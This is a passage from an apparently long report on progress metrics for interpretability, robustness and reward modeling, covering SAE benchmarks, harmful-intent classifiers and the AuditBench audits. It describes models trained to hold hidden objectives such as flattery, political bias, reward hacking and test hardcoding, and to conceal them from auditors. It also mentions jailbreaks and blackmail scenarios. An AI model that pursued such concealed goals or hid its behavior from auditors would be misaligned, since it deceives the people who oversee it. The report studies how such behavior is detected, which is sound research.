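| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Examples with the concept | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both jobs | Labeled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Labeled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its automatic label | A trained SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
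| SAE, feature chosen with the examples | A trained SAE and labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier on activations) | Labeled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Labeled examples | 0.914 | not applicable |

When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose the SAE feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of its weakness at detection came from poor feature labels. Choosing a better feature didn't improve steering, however. The word-count classifier came close to the best methods on detection even though it doesn't use the model's internal activations, so a good detection score is little evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

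Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the steering result in May 2026. They labeled SAE features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's words on which a feature was active, then matched the feature with the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

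This comparison somewhat favors the SAE. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the SAE on concepts that one of its features already matched well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because a plain tag is easier to write about than an automatic label. Still, on the grade for including the concept, the SAE scored nearly as high as prompting, which it hadn't done with the public labels. So some SAE features steer well, and the SAE's low average on AxBench is partly due to the features and labels Wu and colleagues used. But a user who wants to steer toward a particular concept may find that no feature matches it.

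### Classifiers built on SAE features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they built classifiers from the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five ordinary kinds of classifier that use the model's raw activations.

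One study compared two imaginary researchers, one who had only ordinary classifiers and one who also had SAE classifiers. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and is scored on separate test data. Suppose the best ordinary classifier gets 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE classifier gets 0.91, so the second researcher picks the SAE classifier. If it then gets 0.87 on the test data, where the ordinary classifier would have got 0.89, having the SAE classifier lowered her score by 0.02. This design prevents the common mistake of training many SAE classifiers and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

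With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher would have picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score would have been slightly lower. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favor SAEs. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

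They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the classifier had to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The feature was not active on the French phrase.

How useful SAEs appear also depends on the strength of the methods they are compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues first tested SAE classifiers that read only the last word of each text, and these beat ordinary classifiers on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE classifiers could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once the researchers let the ordinary classifiers use the whole text too.

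Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to do slightly better on practical tasks, but the trend could be due to chance. Most of the designs had improved on their predecessors at reconstruction.

At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognize that a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on different prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the test prompts.

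Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on more of it. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's AUROC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the retrained one, so the reconstruction had lost information useful for the task.

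The probe scored 0.999, so no method could have beaten it by a meaningful margin, and the experiment could only show whether SAEs would match it. Smith and colleagues say they would have been content with a slightly worse result. The size of the gap discouraged them, as did similar failures elsewhere. For example, Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE classifiers at detecting deceptive behavior.

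SAEs did help both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the sets by punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main experiment, which also made the linear probe more reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that conflicted with the labels in a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the feature was often correct. In a sample of the labels, about 25% were wrong according to a vote of three language models. An ordinary classifier also identified many of the same bad labels, so the SAE may have been convenient but not necessary for finding them.

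### Finding a planted behavior

All these tasks begin with a known concept, whereas in an audit, an auditor tries to discover a behavior that someone else has planted in a model. Auditing is closer to what people hope interpretability will do for safety, and the planted behavior supplies the ground truth, as a planted circuit does for circuit-finding methods. Stephen Casper and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using twelve hidden triggers in an image classifier.

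In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the way it was rewarded, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of auditors found it. The result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much interpretability contributed, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The same people also can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer.

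In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behavior in some copies by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

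The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behavior. With each tool, the agent made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models, or 896 attempts per tool.

| The agent's tool, besides chat | Uses the model's internals? | Audits that found the behavior |
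|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with many openings written by a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's next message, with the same help | no | 53.2% |
| Start its answer for it, with the same help | no | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | yes | 22.3% |

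The best three tools all work on the model's inputs and outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use its internals, including SAEs, two kinds of steering, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, the agent found the behavior in 46.9% of audits on average with these five tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same protection, it found the behavior in about 34% of audits with or without them. On models with the stronger protection, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

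In one case an SAE clearly helped. A document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws, and the agent discovered this by chatting in only one of 16 audits. With an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in eight. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and two of the tools that need no access to internals raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so these counts may be higher than they would be on a new model.

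The success rates depend on the agent as well as the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In two thirds of the audits that offered a tool for continuing raw text, the agent never used it. Steering models toward honesty hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often made false confessions, which the agent then investigated. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence, so the low scores for internal tools are partly provisional.

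The tools' inputs may also have limited their usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues took the SAE's features from the model's activations on 50 general prompts. One model behaved differently only toward Anthropic researchers, and general prompts may never have triggered that behavior. None of the internal tools helped with this model, but having it write the user's messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

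### From usefulness to understanding

The case for downstream tests depends on two inferences, either of which can fail. If a method helps with practical tasks, its account of the model is probably at least partly true, and if it doesn't help, the account is probably wrong or too vague to matter.

A method can be useful without correctly explaining how the model works. The linear probe for harmful requests was nearly perfect, but Smith and colleagues suggest that its direction may mix many concepts rather than being a direction the model uses. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily control it. The classifier that counted words is an extreme case, since it was useful but didn't describe the model at all.

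An accurate interpretation of a model can also do worse on a practical task than a simpler method. Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, so that a classifier limited to those concepts would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. After the experiment, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform simpler methods. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, because it depends on what the data's labelers considered harmful. A perfect SAE would also have features for the accidental patterns, and a classifier could use them. Alternatively, their own SAEs may have lacked important features, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

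The "living room" feature is a smaller example. It is correctly described as "active on the English phrase", and someone who knew that would have predicted its failure in French, but the failure still counted against the SAE on the task.

Defenders of downstream tests can reply that no single result has to carry the inference. Orgad and colleagues ask that an advantage hold across different settings and random seeds, and that an intervention have its intended effect without damaging other abilities. An advantage that recurs on varied, unfamiliar tasks is hard to explain unless the method has captured something real. Bayes' rule shows how much difference repetition makes:

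new odds that the account is true = old odds × P(result if true) / P(result if false).

Suppose a method with a true account beats the best alternative on 30% of tasks, and a method with a false account does so on 10%. One win then triples the odds that the account is true, and five wins in a row would multiply them by 243. One loss changes the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The 30% and 10% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

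That last figure assumes that the five tasks are unrelated. If the same shortcut works on all of them, five wins provide little more evidence than one. In AuditBench, for example, having the model continue raw text revealed the behavior in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker protection, probably because those models had learned about their behavior from similar text. The gain was much smaller on models trained on conversations, and it nearly vanished with the stronger protection. A benchmark with only document-trained models would have made this tool look far more general than it is.

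Steering provides somewhat better evidence than classification because it changes the model. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics mainly by when the features were active, yet turning a feature up usually made the model write about its topic. When they stopped selecting features for their effect on the output, performance fell only modestly. A label that matches both when a feature is active and what it does is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. But this evidence doesn't show how the model normally uses the feature.

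### The field's practical record

Potts, who is also one of AxBench's creators, thinks critics underrate what interpretability has already achieved. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of visualizing networks to design the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Potts also argues that years of studying how attention behaves produced many improvements to transformers, including the ways of encoding word positions that let current models read very long texts.

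Orgad and colleagues add a case from robotics. Researchers identified bad demonstrations using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. They matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the original training data.

These examples show that interpretability has sometimes been useful. They are weaker evidence of how often it is useful, because nobody has counted the failed attempts, and in most cases nobody knows whether trial and error would have produced the same improvement. Potts also includes informal analysis of networks, which goes well beyond the methods in AxBench or AuditBench. Orgad and colleagues cite a study of citations, which found that other researchers mostly take ideas from interpretability papers and seldom credit those papers with a change to a model's training or design.

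Potts concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in safety. He cites a version of GPT-4o that became extremely flattering toward users in 2025. People noticed the problem from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or suggested the solution. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams that try to make it misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail.

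AuditBench partly supports this view. Tests of the model's inputs and outputs worked best. But against the best-protected models that had learned from conversations, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool did much better than ordinary chat. Behavioral testing had already begun to fail on these models, and interpretability did not yet make up for those failures.

### Why there is no common score

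Robustness researchers can compare two classifiers using a single number, even if different teams built them years apart. Tests of interpretability on practical tasks don't yet allow such comparisons, although each test produces numbers that anyone can check.

Interpretability lacks agreed progress metrics partly because a method's rank depends on the task. In AxBench, difference-in-means had the highest average score for detecting concepts but came far behind prompting at steering. Averaging the two scores would require deciding how much each task matters, and adding a third task, such as auditing, might change the order again. SAEBench keeps its eight scores separate for a similar reason.

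The baselines that interpretability methods are compared with also keep improving. In AxBench, prompting scored 0.71 on average with the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 with the larger one, while SAEs stayed between 0.16 and 0.17 on both, so the gap widened. It also widens when someone invents a better ordinary classifier. Comparing methods with these baselines is a sensible way to choose a tool but a poor way to track progress, because an interpretability method can improve every year and still fall further behind. Researchers could also report raw scores, but these would rise whenever the models improved, regardless of what interpretability contributed.

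Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. In the work they cite, an agent that compared activations before and after such training could infer what the training was about much more accurately than one that only asked questions. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a concentrated trace, and an auditor would often have no earlier copy of the model to compare. AuditBench can also underrate an agent. Its models kept whatever odd habits Llama already had, so an agent could discover a real fault and get no credit because nobody had planted it.

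The most convincing test would use faults that arose in ordinary training and were later confirmed by other means. GPT-4o's flattery is one candidate. An auditor who hadn't heard of it could examine the uncorrected model with and without interpretability tools. But only a company with access to the model's internals could set this up, and most language models that could serve as auditors were probably trained on text about the case.

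## How the missing measure distorts comparisons of the three fields

Funders of AI safety research have to compare fields that report very different things. Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in interpretability to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money. A funder who followed this advice would find scores for classifiers and reward models, but none for how well anyone understands a model. With only this evidence, the funder could credit safety research with gains that came from larger models, leave a field out, treat numbers in different units as comparable, or miss failures that nobody recorded as a number.

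### Scores that rise with the size of the model

Larger language models trained on more data do better on most tests, including many safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far safety benchmarks reflect this general improvement. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

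1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per test.
2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that every test counts equally at the start.
3. Find the weights w, one per test, that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1.) Statisticians call this weighted total the first principal component.
4. Calculate the capability score of model i as sᵢ = Σ wⱼbᵢⱼ, where bᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on test j.

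If there were only two tests, each weighted 0.71, a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.42. In the actual data, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation, as a percentage, between the models' results on this score and on each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations on which a language model grades answers as people would, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with the computing power used in training. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1% with capability.

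To show that a correlation of 78.7% is high, Ren and colleagues mention that the mathematics scores of two American college admission tests correlate at 81.5%, and that pairs of capability tests correlate at 67.5% on average. The comparison with pairs is a little unfair, because a combined score is less noisy than any single test. A component that explains 70.8% of the variance should correlate at about √0.708, or 84%, with a typical test used to compute it. MT-Bench comes close to that, so it behaves almost like another capability test, while Chatbot Arena's correlation is clearly lower.

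The results for robustness depended on the kind of test:

| Test | Inputs | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Sentence pairs collected to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% |
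| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with an ending chosen by gradients | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs altered by up to 8/255 per pixel value | −41.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that capability alone may raise scores more easily on static tests, whose inputs never change, than on dynamic attacks. The alterations in AdvGLUE made little difference, since the correlation with capability was already 61.7% for the unaltered tasks. But the three sets of jailbreaks also consisted of prompts prepared in advance, and only PGD adapted to each model. The correlations for jailbreaks may instead be low because jailbreaks test whether a model refuses, while ANLI tests whether it answers correctly, which a more capable model is more likely to do.

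For image classifiers, these results suggest that general ability doesn't explain robust accuracy. This fits Bunzel's finding in *VanillaBench* that robust classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images. Larger networks and extra data have still helped the top models on RobustBench, so better defenses don't account for all of the gains there.

The evidence about reward modeling is less direct, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena score chat models and Ren and colleagues didn't test a benchmark for reward models. Size alone clearly doesn't determine the rankings on RewardBench 2, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

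Interpretability scores can also rise with capability if a language model writes the explanations. In Khan and colleagues' test of agents on planted circuits, for example, the quality of the descriptions depended heavily on which language model ran the agent. If interpretability researchers adopted this score, their field would seem to advance whenever a company released a better language model. The explanations would be better, but the researchers would not have caused the improvement.

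Later work shows that the link between safety scores and capability is less stable than a single correlation suggests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the average of the accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognized as safe correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 for the first nine models tested. A correlation for one metric on one set of models may therefore not hold for a whole research field.

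Greater capability can also make safety scores fall. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that GPT-5 may get a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. A fall in a field's scores may therefore not mean that its methods have become worse.

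### A field left out of the count

Ren and colleagues called their study the most extensive analysis of safety benchmarks up to that time, but its results don't include interpretability. They explain that they left out "transparency", a broader name for work on making models understandable, along with other areas that lacked well-established benchmarks.

Newer benchmarks wouldn't have solved the problem. The method compares how models rank on safety with how they rank on capability, so it needs a safety score for each model. MIB and SAEBench, both from 2025, mainly rank procedures for studying models. A researcher could run one procedure on 26 models and score it on each, but a low score might mean that the model was hard to understand, that the procedure suited it badly, or that the model couldn't do the test task.

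The studies from 2026 have the same gap. Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* classifies 40. All of these benchmarks test what a model does. That is a reasonable choice for studies of agents, but someone who surveyed safety research through such studies would learn nothing about interpretability.

Leaving interpretability out may affect decisions as well as surveys. Ren and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence where effort and money go, though they offer no data on funding. They recommend that researchers concentrate on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves, and they list areas whose benchmarks have high, low and negative correlations with general capabilities. Interpretability isn't on the list, so funders can't use these results to decide whether it meets the criterion. It also avoids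 the doubts raised about areas with high correlations.

Some AI developers also use test scores in their safety policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), xAI and Magic use capability benchmarks to set thresholds for extra safeguards. A company that wanted an equivalent rule for interpretability, such as not releasing a model until it understood a certain share of the model's behavior, would have no score to base it on.

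### Numbers without a common unit

Even when all three fields report numbers, the numbers measure different things. Robust accuracy and pairwise accuracy measure models, while a circuit score measures a method applied to one task in one model. Barez and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers describe circuits for the same behavior in terms of attention heads, neurons or learned features. Researchers who use learned features must also show that the features reproduce the model's activations.

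Similar names can hide such differences. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalog of 195 AI safety benchmarks, describes "metric collision", in which benchmarks use the same label for scores calculated in different ways. The paper acknowledges that it relies on examples and does not count how often this happens. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the faithfulness of circuits are clear cases of metric collision.

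Wang and colleagues show that treating scores for related things as interchangeable can mislead. They compared 18 models on three of their agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a weak agent can look safe.

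The choice of formula also matters within one benchmark. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe". If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, so its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program would score 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with usable answers, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

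Wang and colleagues at first thought there was a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, because the rank correlation across seven models was −0.64. Across 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The results in *R-Align* also seem to rest on seven reward models, so they should be read with caution. If safety scores within one field can't replace one another, people have even less reason to compare a robustness score with a circuit score.

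### Failures that leave no number

When Croce and Hein broke published defenses with AutoAttack, each defense got a lower score that anyone could look up. Robustness therefore has a fairly complete record of its failures, which can make it look worse than fields where researchers seldom check old claims.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case in interpretability where two teams studied the same behavior in a neural network and reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. Both papers passed peer review. A third paper later found that each team was partly right, but their results weren't comparable because they used different experimental methods. A reader who found only one of the first two papers would see a confident explanation and no sign of the dispute.

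According to Lan and colleagues, much of what researchers know about weaknesses in published work stays in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where it is hard to find and may be deleted. They propose a public platform where people could attach failed replications, small counterexamples and comments to a claim at any time. It would also record which claims and assumptions each claim depends on, so if one failed, readers could see what else was in doubt. They don't want a checklist to become the final test of a study, because passing one could create a false sense of rigor.

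Even the people who rely on a result miss some of its failures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat data, but that didn't generalize to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can stop working without producing an error message. They add that researchers often report results on carefully chosen examples and may leave out the cases where a method failed. Readers can't calculate a method's failure rate from papers that omit these cases.

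*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study that shows one way to make a more systematic record. It compares the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the method behind each claim. For example, a claim that a component causes a behavior needs evidence from an intervention, not just a correlation. The team has not published the list of papers and plans to share its annotations on request, after the researchers who made the claims have had time to review them. This is considerate, but readers can't yet look up a particular claim the way they can look up a broken defense on RobustBench.

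Reward modeling is somewhere between the two. In *R-Align*, training with the reward model RRM-32B ruined a policy, but RRM-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't change. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would miss the failure. Criticism of interpretability metrics can have equally little effect, since some researchers still report the SAEBench scores that Chanin rejected in an audit.

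### How recent reviews describe the three fields

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table describing each technical safeguard in words. It describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as effective at teaching beneficial behavior, but says that training too hard for approval can make models deceptive or flattering. Adversarial training is listed as effective against misuse, with remaining weaknesses. According to the table, interpretability and verification tools can support more confident claims about safety, but are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice". A separate entry describes monitoring models' internal computations as potentially efficient for detecting deception but not yet reliable.

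None of these entries contains a score, so the reviewers treated the three fields alike in the table. But in the chapter's summary of recent changes, they note that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains fairly high. They could describe this trend because researchers measure how often attacks succeed. They don't mention interpretability or reward models in the summary. In the same publication, they note that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, so interpretability isn't the only area that lacks numbers.

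The long survey by Barez and colleagues includes formulas for scoring faithfulness, completeness and stability, and a comparison of types of SAE. But for evidence of what interpretability has explained, it returns three times to the same case study, induction heads. Researchers found that removing these heads harms a small model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and that the heads appear during training just as this ability suddenly improves. This is good evidence about one mechanism, but it doesn't measure how much of a model researchers can explain today, or how that compares with five years ago.

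Specialist studies contain more numbers, but *VanillaBench* and *R-Align* compared models, whereas the competition on MIB compared methods.

When developers test their own models, they sometimes use interpretability to produce a number, such as the rate of harmful behavior that Anthropic measured after steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate measures how the model behaved, not whether Anthropic understood it better than the previous model.

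### The three fields against the five requirements

The table below is this report's own analysis. It applies the five requirements for a progress metric to one leading score from each field.

| Field and score | Fixed target | Independent answer | Reliable ranking | Link to what people want to know | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness: robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes, the original labels | Mostly, for ordinary adversarial training | Limited to small pixel changes | Yes, though no entry is newer than 2024 |
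| Reward modeling: accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Partly, since researchers calculate it in several ways | Firm for mathematics, weaker for facts and safety | Good between tests of checked answers, weaker against people's votes | Good for choosing among responses, poor for PPO | Yes, over 100 reward models |
| Interpretability: circuit scores on MIB | Partly, since its two scores serve different aims | Only in networks with planted circuits | Weak where the best methods nearly tie | Largely untested | Low, with four teams in the 2025 competition |

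Other researchers might judge some of these entries differently. Choosing SAEBench for the last row would change the details. Robustness would also look much worse for language models than for images.

Readers can't use the table to rank the fields by percentage gain. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 66.58% in March 2021 to 75.28% for the current leader, which is a 13% gain in accuracy or a 26% fall in errors. If a reward model goes from ranking 90% of pairs correctly to 95%, its accuracy rises by 6%. If its errors are independent, its success at picking the best of four responses rises from 73% to 86%, an 18% gain. In the MIB competition, on the Mary task in GPT-2, the combined method beat EAP-IG by 31% on CPR and tied with it on CMD.

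The scales also have different baselines and upper limits, since a reward model that guesses at random gets 50% of pairs right and CPR can go well above 1. Expressing every result as a percentage hides these differences, and it can't show whether one more point of robust accuracy matters more than a slightly better circuit.

### Slow progress or unmeasured progress

Interpretability may lack an accepted score partly because it has made little progress of the kind people hope for. If researchers could reliably explain and repair large models, they would probably have found a way to demonstrate it, and others would have copied the demonstration. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* supports a version of this view, arguing that every current method scores zero on the strictest test. SAEs have also done poorly against simple baselines on practical tasks, where researchers could measure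 performance.

Slow progress can't be the whole explanation, however, because a field can measure failure precisely, as robustness researchers did when accuracy under attack fell to zero for four defenses in 2018. Progress may also be real but hard to score. AlphaZero's chess ideas helped grandmasters, but no circuit benchmark would measure that.

Experts may be able to compare the fields without a shared score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to decide which problems are most urgent. The contributors could consider how serious a risk is and whether a solution already exists. For instance, they describe the science of preventing image-based abuse as "comparatively mature" and say that the main obstacle is adoption, which a leaderboard could not have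 shown.

Expert judgment has weaknesses too. Experts can agree on what to study next without agreeing on how far each field has come. They also learn about a field mostly from published work, so if failed interpretability studies are shared only in private messages, a panel may overrate the methods that failed. Their judgments would be easier to check if they predicted results, such as how much a new tool will help auditors find planted behaviors, and compared their predictions with what happened.

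To tell slow progress from unmeasured progress, researchers would have to apply old and new methods to the same models. Barez and colleagues propose a score that would suit this purpose:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

The predictions are people's guesses about what a model will do on new inputs. Suppose people guess correctly 60% of the time without an explanation, 63% with explanations from 2022 methods, and 75% with explanations from 2026 methods. Utility would have risen from 3 to 15 points, so the field would have made progress that didn't show up in its usual scores. If the 2026 methods also gave 63%, progress in helping people predict models would have been slow. With 400 independent guesses per group, chance would typically change the gap between two groups by about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

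The models and behaviors would have to be new to everyone, since researchers may have tuned recent methods on familiar examples. Another group should test the model's behavior without seeing its internals, because interpretability would otherwise get credit for what ordinary testing can reveal. Researchers should also repeat the experiment on several kinds of behavior. If new methods did better on some and worse on others, neither "slow" nor "unmeasured" would describe the field as a whole. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* suggests a harder version, in which researchers use a model's internals to predict failures that nobody has observed.

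The closest existing evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared SAE designs from a period of little more than a year and found that newer designs were not reliably better on practical tasks. For SAEs used as classifiers in that period, slow progress is therefore the more likely explanation. Circuit-finding methods improved on MIB in 2025, but nobody has tested whether the better circuits help people predict what a model will do.
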